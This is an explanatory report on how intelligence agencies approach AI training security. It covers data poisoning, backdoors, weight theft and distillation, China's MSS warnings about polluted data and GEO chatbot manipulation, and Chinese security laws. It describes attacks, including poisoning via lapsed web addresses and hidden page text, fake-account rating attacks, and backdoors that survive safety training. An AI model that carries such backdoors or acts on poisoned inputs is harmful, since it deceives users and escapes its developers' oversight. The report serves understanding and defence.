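# Intelligence and Counterintelligence Agencies in the Security of AI Training

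## How AI models are made, how the process can be attacked, and which agencies defend it

Intelligence agencies gather secret information about foreign states and groups. Counterintelligence agencies try to detect and stop foreign spying, theft and sabotage. In recent years both have begun working on the security of artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the security of training, the process that produces an AI model. China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) has warned the public about polluted training data. American agencies investigate the theft of AI secrets and test models before companies release them. Agencies in Britain, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and Czechia do some of the same work.

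The agencies want to protect the training pipeline, which is everything that turns raw data into a finished model, including the computers and the staff who run them. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a file of billions of numerical settings, called weights, which are gradually adjusted during training. An attacker can steal the model by copying its weights, or change what it does by interfering with training. The companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs.

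### From raw data to a working model

Making an AI model starts with data, most of it text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook from Leiden University, lists the stages in order as acquiring a dataset, pretraining, fine-tuning and inference, when people use the model. Developers take much of the text from the public web, because bigger datasets make better models. A catalogue of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than any staff could read.

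An attacker can try data poisoning, which means putting false or malicious material into training data so that the model learns something its makers did not intend. This does not always require a break-in. Some public datasets, for instance, are only lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy a lapsed address and change the content there. One defence is provenance, a checkable record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it. Outsiders often have no such record, even for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that the developers of many such models do not publish the exact data mixture, the filtering steps or the order of training.

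Developers next filter the data, mostly with automatic rules, to remove duplicates, junk and other material they do not want. This catches some poisoned data, though NIST warns that finding it in a large body of text may be very difficult. Developers can also check a downloaded file's cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since somebody took the fingerprint, but a file that was already poisoned by then will still match.

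In pretraining, a program running on large clusters of specialised chips feeds the filtered text to the model and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The code matters as much as the data, because anyone who can alter the training program, or an open-source library it relies on, can change the resulting model without touching the data. An attacker could also steal the training methods as well as the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A rival that steals the methods, and has enough chips and engineers to use them, gets those savings without doing the research.

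A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning fixes that with much smaller and better datasets. In NIST's example, people first write ideal answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of answers. The developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and the main model practises until its answers score well. Real pipelines have more steps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained from scratch on AMD chips, lists six stages from pretraining to the last round of practice, with a saved copy of the weights from each.

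Fine-tuning gives an attacker two openings. Developers may collect the answers and comparisons from a large number of people, any of whom could deliberately submit harmful ones. Many developers also skip pretraining and start from someone else's model, whose maker may have planted a backdoor or failed to keep one out. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training, so even a careful developer can inherit one.

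Before release, developers test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. These evaluations are a weak defence against backdoors, because a backdoored model will appear normal in any test that does not include the trigger. They also give more people access to the unreleased model, possibly including government testers.

The finished weights are then stored as a file. In a 2024 study of how to protect weights, RAND called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because a thief gets the result of all the spending on data, research and computing. Weight theft means copying that file without permission. The Instella model has 16 billion weights, which take up 32 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common format, and fit on a cheap memory stick. Frontier models are much larger, but they are also stored as files that can be copied.

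Last, the company serves the model to users, usually by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send in questions. Customers can copy a good deal of the model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Researchers use distillation routinely, often to make a small, cheap version of their own large model, and a competitor can use it to imitate a product without seeing the weights. NIST reports proofs that nobody can recover a hidden model exactly by questioning it, and that even reproducing its behavior exactly is computationally infeasible in general. These proofs offer limited protection, because an imitator only wants similar performance. Providers can limit how many questions a customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, but NIST expects motivated, well-resourced attackers to get around both.

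*Agentic Large Language Models* describes how models that act in the world generate new data, which developers then use for more training. This may give an attacker who missed the first round of data collection another chance to tamper with the data.

Attackers can target people at every stage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 ways to obtain a lab's know-how, including bribing, blackmailing or seducing an employee, placing a candidate in a job, approaching former staff, and getting a researcher to talk at a conference. The experts they consulted treated human spying as the most serious category. A lab can confine its weights to a few guarded servers, but its know-how is also in laptops, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a short conversation. These are 20 specialists' judgements of what is feasible and do not show how often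 it happens.

### Integrity and confidentiality

The attacks that alter a model, such as poisoning its data, tampering with its code or hiding a backdoor in a downloaded model, are what security specialists call threats to integrity. Stealing weights or know-how, or copying a model through its outputs, threatens confidentiality, although NIST follows machine-learning researchers in classifying these attacks under "privacy". Other kinds of attack, such as knocking a service offline, matter less here.

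Agencies stress different threats. The MSS's warnings about polluted data concern integrity, while the American theft cases and the 2026 accusation that Chinese companies copied American models concern confidentiality.

The two also call for different defences. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compared seven data components of AI, from training data to weights, with established security practice. It found that access controls, monitoring and encryption, which organisations have used for decades, would deal with many of the risks. The clearest exceptions were poisoned training data and backdoors, since encrypting a poisoned file does not make it safe to train on.

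Protecting a model against theft can even conflict with protecting it against tampering. The Instella developers published their data mixtures, code and intermediate weights, which lets anyone look for tampering but means none of that material is secret. A frontier lab that hides its data and methods from spies also hides them from outsiders who might spot a problem. Attackers can also use theft and tampering together. Stolen weights help in planning further attacks on the same model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a scheme in which someone poisons a model's training data so that the deployed model later leaks its maker's secrets.

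### The agencies

Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications and break codes, and often also protect their own country's systems. Examples are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain. NSA describes its work as signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and says it also "enables computer network operations", which include hacking foreign targets. In 2023 it created the AI Security Center, which by October 2026 had become the Super Intelligence Security Center.

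The FBI handles domestic counterintelligence in the United States, and MI5 handles it in Britain. Both deal mainly with people, such as employees recruited as spies, planted job candidates, and engineers who leave with files. In China, a single ministry, the MSS, handles counterintelligence, foreign intelligence, and political security.

Civilian cyber agencies help companies and public bodies defend their networks. The American one is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does similar work but is part of GCHQ, a signals intelligence agency. Its counterparts in Australia and New Zealand also belong to signals intelligence agencies.

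Civilian AI testers examine the models themselves. The American tester is CAISI, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department and took a new name in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and checks foreign rivals' systems for backdoors. It has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST also lists joint work between the centre and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute.

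CISA, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are civilian bodies, not intelligence services. They do not run spies or intercept communications, but they work closely with agencies that do. CAISI's remit includes developing tests with the American intelligence agencies, so a lab that deals with a civilian tester may be dealing indirectly with intelligence agencies too.

### How far an agency can go

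An agency can be involved in AI training to very different degrees. In rising order of its hold over a lab, it can do any of the following:

1. Public warning. The agency tells companies or citizens about a danger, and they decide what to do about it. The MSS's notices on polluted data belong here.
2. Technical guidance. The agency explains how to defend a system. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British cyber centres, is advice on protecting data that nobody has to follow. In October 2026 NSA (2026) joined CAISI and others in similar advice on handling AI incidents.
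3. Sharing threat information. Here knowledge moves in both directions and continuously. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates this from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority about one event. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a rehearsal: for four hours, officials and companies worked through a simulated attack on an AI system and looked for points at which they could exchange information.
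4. Vetting and investigation. The agency screens staff, or opens a case against a suspected thief, with legal powers that a company lacks.
5. Testing models. The agency gets access to a model, sometimes before release, and measures what it can do. CAISI's own tests are unclassified. NSA has a key part in the American government's voluntary testing programme, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.
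6. Influence over release. The agency affects whether or when a company puts a model on the market. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, described an NSA effort of this kind as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

Secrecy does not increase steadily along this scale. For example, a civilian body can test models openly, while an intelligence agency may only publish advice. A company may also feel pressured to take a voluntary step if it fears what might follow a refusal.

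### The case for the agencies, and the objections

The first reason to involve intelligence agencies is that they may have information companies lack. A company sees attacks on its own systems, but an agency that reads a foreign service's communications may learn of an attack before it starts, or learn who was behind an earlier one. The agencies also have legal powers and technical staff cleared to see secret evidence. When NSA set up its AI unit in 2023, a spokesperson made roughly this argument, citing the agency's "technical expertise, threat insights, and authorities" (Blaze News, *NSA to launch AI security center to oversee development and integration*).

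Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five levels. The fourth, which covers many state-sponsored hacking groups, is equivalent to 100 experienced people working for a year on one operation with up to $10 million. The fifth is equivalent to 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion. Defending against such attackers would require shielded buildings, background checks to government standards and limits on researchers' travel. The study concludes that some of this may be impossible without government help.

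One objection is that NSA both attacks and defends. If it finds a flaw in a widely used AI system, it should report the flaw as a defender but might prefer to keep it secret for eavesdropping, and outsiders cannot see which it chose. Another objection concerns domestic surveillance. A critic quoted by Blaze News in 2023 wanted Congress to limit "domestic spying operations", and frontier labs hold many citizens' private conversations. NSA's mandate is also in question. Its *Super Intelligence Security Center* page gives the unit's mission as secure AI within national security systems and the defence industry. A company that sells a chatbot to the public does not obviously fall under that mission, yet by August 2026, as DiMolfetta reported, NSA wanted access to "all" models.

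Strict security also hinders research, which depends on people talking to each other. The specialists in the RAND study disagreed about how much security was justified, partly along professional lines. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most with an intelligence background thought them essential against a state. On the wider measures, advocates of strict security generally accepted that it would be expensive and disruptive, and opponents generally accepted that the threat was real, but they disagreed about whether protecting a given company's secrets justified the disruption.

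## China's Ministry of State Security and its warnings about polluted training data

The MSS runs an account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, where it posts security advice for the public. Since 2023 its posts have included warnings about false and malicious material in AI training data. In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, published a signed article on the risks of AI as a whole. The posts matter because the ministry's political mission affects what it considers clean data, and because they spread some striking statistics.

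### The warnings from 2023 to 2025

In a post on 16 November 2023, the ministry listed data poisoning among the dangers of AI, along with data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military risks. It defined poisoning as a deliberate attack, according to *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry said poisoned data could make a smart car crash or sway public opinion through the media. Cai covered the same post for the South China Morning Post in *China’s spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* and noted its call for tighter laws and a crackdown on crime. Neither account mentions an actual case of poisoning.

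A post by the ministry on 15 October 2024 dealt more with the use of AI than with its training. Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024) lists leaks of private data through chatbots, false information, hacked smart devices, and phishing by foreign intelligence agencies. The ministry also warned that recommendation systems trap people in "filter bubbles", which hostile foreign forces might exploit for "ideological infiltration". The article does not mention training data, but in 2026 the ministry made much the same argument about poisoned data.

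The ministry devoted a post to polluted training data on 5 August 2025. It wrote that AI data often contains false information, invented stories and biased opinions. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the ministry listed manipulated financial markets, public panic and fatal medical decisions as examples of the possible damage. The ministry also described "recursive pollution", in which false text from one model enters the training data of later models and the errors build up. It proposed supervising data at the source, assessing risks, and regularly cleaning polluted data. *AI: from technology myth to security alarm* (Lan, 2025) adds that the ministry wanted a tiered system of data protection under China's existing cybersecurity and data laws.

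The August notice appeared on the Ministry of State Security's WeChat account, and Zou and Lan both attribute it to that ministry. Some English-language reports instead credited the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

### Where the 11.2% figure comes from

The August post popularized the statistic that a model's harmful output rises by 11.2% if only 0.01% of its training text is false. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper, also reported that harmful output still rises by 7.2% with 0.001% false text. Both newspapers attribute the numbers to unnamed research.

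The source is almost certainly *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*. According to Kowatek's account of the paper, *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 7% of answers were harmful when the researchers poisoned 0.001% of the data. The ministry did not name the paper, so the identification depends on the match between this result and the lower of the two Chinese figures.

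The researchers simulated an attack by planting false medical text in a popular public dataset, training language models on the result, and measuring how often the models gave harmful medical answers. The models had 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. Some of the false text was in parts of web pages that browsers do not display but data-collection programs can read. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests. A developer who relied on those tests would not have detected the poisoning, which is arguably more worrying than either percentage.

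In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words of English, the length of seven or eight long novels. Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack at the same rate on LLaMA 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, would need 40,000 articles, an average of 500 tokens each, and that writing them with AI would cost under $100. At that length and price, an attack on the 100-billion-token set would need 2,000 articles and cost less than $5. At 0.01%, it would need 20,000 articles and cost less than $50.

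These sums cover only the cost of writing the articles. An attacker also has to get them into the dataset and past the developer's filters. The LLaMA 2 figure is an estimate, since nobody ran that attack.

The ministry turned a narrow finding into a general one. The researchers chose medical topics, wrote false text about them, and counted harmful medical answers. The ministry's version covers any false text and any harmful output. If that were true, every model trained on the web would already have the problem, because far more than one word in ten thousand on the web is false. The attack works because the false text is concentrated on a few topics. A million tokens are a tiny share of a dataset of 100 billion, but they may be a large part of what it contains about one drug or vaccine, leaving a model little else to learn from on that subject.

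The phrase "rises by 11.2%" is also ambiguous. It could mean 11.2 more harmful answers in every hundred, or an increase of about a ninth in the previous rate. If a clean model gave ten harmful answers in a hundred, that number would rise to about 21 under the first reading and about 11 under the second. The Chinese reports do not give the starting rate. Carew, a physician who reviewed the paper, also pointed out that the researchers used only one training dataset.

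Research outside medicine better supports a general warning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on data with even a small poisoned fraction produces harmful behaviour, and that the safeguards around OpenAI's GPT models did not prevent it. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on what it called the largest study of data poisoning to date. Its *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. In the study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model tested, which suggests that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and teaching a model a convincing lie may be harder.

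That study has also been misreported. 郭媛丹 (Guo Yuandan) writes in *国际合作必不可少,普通用户也有贡献,治理AI“投毒”需结合多方力量*, a Global Times article on the ministry's 2026 warning, that 250 documents compromised a model with 130 billion parameters (weights), but the largest model in the study had 13 billion.

Zou's article on the August notice includes two more similar figures from Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity in Beijing. In one study, 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis by 73%. In another, three altered images led self-driving cars to collide in 92% of tests. Zou names neither study. Without the total number of medical records, a reader cannot tell whether 5,000 was a tiny fraction of the dataset or half of it.

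### The trade in poisoned answers

In March 2026 Chinese state television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed a trade in manipulating chatbots. According to 数据猿 (Shuju Yuan) in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, a merchant pays a marketing firm to fill the web with articles containing chosen keywords, and chatbots that draw on them start recommending the merchant. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO, after search engine optimisation, the older business of pushing websites up the search rankings.

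The ministry warned about polluted training data on 21 April 2026, and state television carried the warning in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* (王莉 [Wang Li], 2026). The text describes a data-poisoning industry in which some people develop the tools or generate the content, while others register accounts, post in bulk and manipulate rankings. The ministry wrote that businesses often use poisoning against competitors and that it may also involve espionage. A small amount of false content can become a model's "standard answer" through repeated training.

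The ministry's account does not distinguish between two ways of influencing a chatbot's answers. Xiao Xinguang, the chairman of the security company Antiy, explained the difference to Guo. Part of an answer comes from what the model learned in training, and part from web pages that the chatbot looks up when a user asks a question. In Xiao's example, the maker of a poor-quality food presents it as healthy, invents product comparisons, and gets them onto sites that the chatbot searches. The chatbot may then recommend the product to a user who asks about dieting. This does not change the model's weights, so the false answer should disappear once the pages are removed. If the same pages enter a training set, the developer may have to retrain the model. Much of what GEO firms sell probably works through lookup, since clients want quick results and training a large model takes months.

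The April text also describes backdoors, which the ministry calls model poisoning. In its account, a keyword or a type of product triggers the model to respond with false information prepared in advance. The ministry singles out government, medicine and finance as areas at risk. Its description agrees with the research on backdoors, apart from one technical mistake. The ministry lists fine-tuning, plug-ins and tampering with interfaces as ways to put hidden instructions into a model's weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but a malicious plug-in or interface normally changes only the model's inputs or outputs, and a developer can remove it without changing the model.

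Guo's experts also described an attack on the feedback that developers collect from users. Networks of fake accounts ask leading questions until the chatbot gives a wrong answer, then rate the wrong answer highly and the right one badly. A model trained on those ratings learns to give the wrong answer.

The ministry asked AI companies to check where their text comes from and keep records to trace it, and asked users to report suspicious recommendations. Enforcement falls to other bodies, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By early May it had added data poisoning to a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, as MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reported. On 18 June the MSS posted another warning, about attackers who tamper with open-source code libraries and commercial software tools. GMT8 Press' *Software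 "Supply Chain Poisoning" is gaining momentum* (2026) reports that the warning drew on several recent cases, whose consequences included stolen passwords and attackers running their own code on victims' machines. The alert covered software in general, but AI developers rely on open-source libraries throughout training.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article appeared on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, the internet regulator's journal. Cowhig (2026) translates its title as a call to build "a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence" in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen opens with the Party's policy on AI, in which innovation is the driving force and security is the baseline. 金融界's (Jinrongjie's) *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces, in Chinese, the part on risks.

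| Risk | What Chen wrote |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, machine-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk. |
| Cyber attack and defence | AI now finds software flaws and builds malware much faster, which endangers China's critical infrastructure. |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies gather Chinese data with AI tools, and careless users put sensitive material into foreign AI products. |
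| Unequal development | Some countries use blacklists, export controls and closed systems to hold others back. |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms and data poisoning may amplify existing social biases, and the law lags behind. |
| Warfare | The side whose algorithms see, judge and strike more precisely gains the initiative. |

Foreign coverage concentrated on the second risk because Chen named two American models there, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that the text gives the names in both Chinese and English. Chen presented the models as signs of a new stage in which AI finds flaws and carries out attacks automatically. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) emphasises that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

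Chen's claim about what the models can do is credible, and some of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Days before the article appeared, the company had reported that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to hunt for software flaws. The group, which included two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It is less clear whether such abilities have led to more attacks. Martin notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June without a matching rise in cyberattacks. Chen did not discuss China's own hacking.

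The article mentions polluted data only once, under social governance, as something that may amplify bias. Chen does not repeat the 11.2% figure or the April account of the poisoning trade. His proposals are broader. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks, research on chips and software, and specific laws for AI from research to use.

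### What counts as pollution

The ministry uses both "poisoning", which implies that somebody meant to do harm, and "pollution", which covers bad data however it got there. The ministry and the experts around it have used "pollution" for at least three different problems.

The first is sabotage, as in the 2023 definition and in most of the April 2026 text.

The second is poor data that nobody planted to affect a model. Dong Jiwei, who heads an AI research institute at the Chinese company Tongdun, told Science and Technology Daily that pollution can come from careless collection and checking as well as from deliberate poisoning. Dong also warned that false text from polluted models may enter later training sets, which the ministry calls recursive pollution. OECD's *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* (2025) reports that a study by Tsinghua University,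 Ant Group and Nanyang Technological University found models trained on Chinese web data, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to be heavily polluted with pornographic, gambling and spam material. Spammers write such text to reach people or search engines, and the damage to AI is probably a side effect.

Zhang Xi attributed part of the problem to a shortage of Chinese text. Zhang told Zou that Chinese text makes up only 1.3% of the data in the world's large-model datasets, so Chinese developers use machine translations and synthetic text instead.

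The third problem is politically unwelcome content. Zhang described attackers who insert material contrary to China's "core socialist values" and gave the example of foreign models that had produced separatist content about Xizang, Beijing's name for Tibet. That example does not show poisoning, because a foreign model trained on books and newspapers from many countries will learn published arguments for Tibetan independence even if nobody tampers with its data.

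Each problem needs its own remedy. Provenance records help against sabotage, and better filters remove spam and recycled text. Before a developer can remove politically unwelcome content, someone has to decide what counts as unwelcome.

### How the ministry joins data security to ideology

The ministry made its own case most fully in April 2026, when it listed harm to political and ideological security first among the effects of poisoning, ahead of damage to official statistics and to consumers. It argued that hostile forces abroad may use GEO to produce false information and political rumours in bulk, smear the Party and government, and mislead the public. Chatbots would then repeat this material as ordinary answers. According to Chen's article, by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens a day. Because the ministry's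 job includes protecting Party rule, anyone who can change chatbots' answers is a security problem for it.

Part of this argument is sound. The television investigation showed that merchants can pay to change what chatbots recommend, and a foreign government could use the same firms and methods to spread a political claim. Any government would have reason to worry if another state fed its citizens' chatbots false reports about an election or an epidemic.

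The weak point in the ministry's warnings is the standard for calling data polluted. In computer security, data has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission. The ministry also judges the content, and it treats rumours, distortions and attacks on the Party as one category. The ministry could therefore consider a dataset polluted for containing an accurate report of corruption among officials, even if the developer had traced every document to its author and confirmed that nobody had changed a word.

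Every developer filters its data by content, and American companies remove text they consider hateful or dangerous, so a defender of the ministry could argue that no training set is neutral. China differs in who sets the standard and whether anyone can challenge it. As Martin notes, a public AI service there must pass a government security review before launch, so a developer cannot treat the official standard as one opinion among several. If developers remove true but unwelcome reports, their models will have less information about those events, and users will have no way of telling why.

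Political filtering could also worsen the shortage of good Chinese text. Liu Yan, an expert at the security company Qi An Xin, proposed to Guo that models for government, finance, energy and medicine should train only on an approved national dataset that people have reviewed and machines have cleaned. This would make it much harder to corrupt those models by planting false articles on the open web. But it would shrink the supply of text, and developers might fill the gap with the synthetic material that the ministry warns about.

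There is little evidence of a foreign campaign to poison Chinese models. The April text says only that hostile forces "may" use the method, and it names no country, dataset or affected model. Shuju Yuan's retelling drops the "may" and says hostile forces are already doing so. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, was more cautious in Zou's report on the August 2025 notice, saying that attempts to manipulate AI on sensitive topics are usually isolated acts, although together they can weaken public trust.

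## China's security laws and the people and data of its AI companies

The MSS's notices on polluted data are advice that a company can ignore, but the ministry's legal powers are harder to ignore. Four statutes let security agencies ask an AI lab for data or technical help, and one of them also lets the ministry stop a researcher from leaving the country. None of the four gives the MSS day-to-day control of what goes into a training set. Civilian regulators led by the Cyberspace Administration of China have that job.

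| Law or rule | What it can require of a lab | Role of the MSS |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Help with intelligence work, and silence about it | One of the agencies that can ask |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Access to data and equipment | Leads investigations |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Protection of data by grade, and handover to investigators | Can obtain data after approval |
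| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025, in force 2026) | Secure networks, and technical support for investigators | Can ask for support |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Lawful training data, and explanations to inspectors | Not an issuing body |
| Training-data standard (2025) | Sampling, filtering and source records | Not among the drafters |

### What the four laws require

China's legislature passed the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the agencies ask for that help, and Article 16 lets their officers, with approval, enter restricted places, question people and obtain files. The stated limits are mainly in Articles 8 and 19. Article 8 requires intelligence work to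 respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations, and Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets. Anyone who obstructs the work risks up to 15 days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, an analysis published by the Government of Canada, notes that the law does not name the agencies. Its collective term for them covers the MSS and the intelligence branches of the police and the army.

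The Counter-Espionage Law has mattered more to companies that hold data since its revision in 2023. The older version protected state secrets and intelligence. Article 4 of the new one, in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), adds "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security, so a file no longer has to be secret to be covered. If an engineer gave a foreign consultancy an unclassified list of a lab's data suppliers, the case could depend on whether officials thought the list related to national security. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned in *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) that the revision left some key terms undefined.

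The revision also gave state security officers more powers, including access to data and property information, compulsory summonses, and bans on leaving or entering the country (Caixin Global, 2023). Officers can inspect and seize computer equipment, including software, according to Faegre Drinker's briefing *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China* (2023). To read or collect a company's data, they need approval from a state security authority at city level or above, but not from a judge. Article 26 limits them to the data that the counter-espionage task requires. Under Article 41, telecoms and internet companies must give investigators "necessary support and assistance", and a lab that runs a public chatbot would probably count as an internet company.

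A lab may also benefit from this law, which treats cyberattacks on state agencies, classified units and critical infrastructure as espionage. The MSS could therefore investigate a foreign break-in at a lab in one of those groups.

Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as any record in electronic or other form, according to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). That definition is broad enough to include model weights as well as training text. Article 21 classifies data by the harm that would result if someone altered, leaked or stole it. The strictest rules apply to "core" data, which concerns national security or the lifelines of the economy. Article 24 sets up security reviews of data handling that may affect national security, and makes the review decisions final.

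Article 35 is the part of China's Data Security Law most useful to an investigator. Police and state security agencies that need data for national security or a criminal case must go through "strict approval procedures", and the company must then cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $74,000). Article 36 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's permission. If a violation has serious consequences, the fine can reach 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing a Chinese agency.

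The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and its amended text took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 is the first in the law to deal with AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training-data resources and computing power, and to strengthening the monitoring of risks. It gives no agency a new power to demand anything from a lab. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for the article because AI was spreading so fast. The Library of Congress (2026) notes that the amendment also raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad.

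An older duty in the same statute affects labs more directly. Article 30 requires network operators to give police and state security agencies technical support for lawful investigations, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). "Network operator" includes anyone who owns or manages a network or provides a service through one, so it would cover practically every AI company.

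### How much a lab can refuse

The duty to assist intelligence work under Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law has been controversial since 2017. On the broad reading, a company must do whatever an intelligence agency asks. The article has no exemption for private firms, and its secrecy clause would stop a company from warning its customers. On the narrow reading, the words "in accordance with law" mean that an agency needs a specific legal power for each demand, and Article 8 rules out demands that damage a company's lawful interests.

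In 2018, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei argued to American regulators for a narrow reading of China's security laws. It submitted a declaration in which lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun wrote that Chinese law did not give the government the power to make Huawei plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording of the statutes mattered less than whether anyone could enforce their limits against the state.

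For data that a lab already holds in China, the two readings have nearly the same result. The agencies have a specific power to obtain the data and a procedure for approving the request, so even a company that did only what the law strictly requires would have to hand it over. The fine for refusing is trivial for a large company. The greater pressure probably comes from the government's power to withhold permission for the lab's product launches and to summon its managers for questioning.

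The readings differ more over active help, such as planting a backdoor in an open-weight model that foreigners will download. None of the four laws expressly lets an agency order that, although a duty to "assist" could be read to include it. Article 7 would require a lab to keep such a request secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

### The civilian rules for generative AI

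In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security (the police) but not the MSS, issued China's main rules for chatbots. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Article 7 requires developers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, get consent for personal information, and take effective steps to make training data more accurate, objective and diverse. Under Article 4, a service must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that harms the nation's image.

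A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment, and its provider must register its algorithms with the government. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it, but Article 19 forbids them to leak the trade secrets they see. Developers who break the rules face penalties under the data and cybersecurity laws, and regulators can suspend the service.

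The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public. A lab could train a powerful model for internal use without following these rules, but the security agencies' powers have no such exemption.

### The 5% rule

The measures do not limit how much of a dataset may be unlawful, but a national standard, GB/T 45654, has done so since November 2025. According to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), its requirements for training data begin with checks on each source, which can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. Before collecting from a source, the developer checks a random sample and must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the developer checks another sample and must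 not train on the source if more than 5% of that sample is.

The standard defines "illegal and unhealthy" by a list of 29 risks. Many of them, such as terrorism, obscenity, racial discrimination and breaches of privacy, would worry regulators in any country. Others are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. The 5% rule therefore covers both kinds of risk, which the MSS also groups together as pollution.

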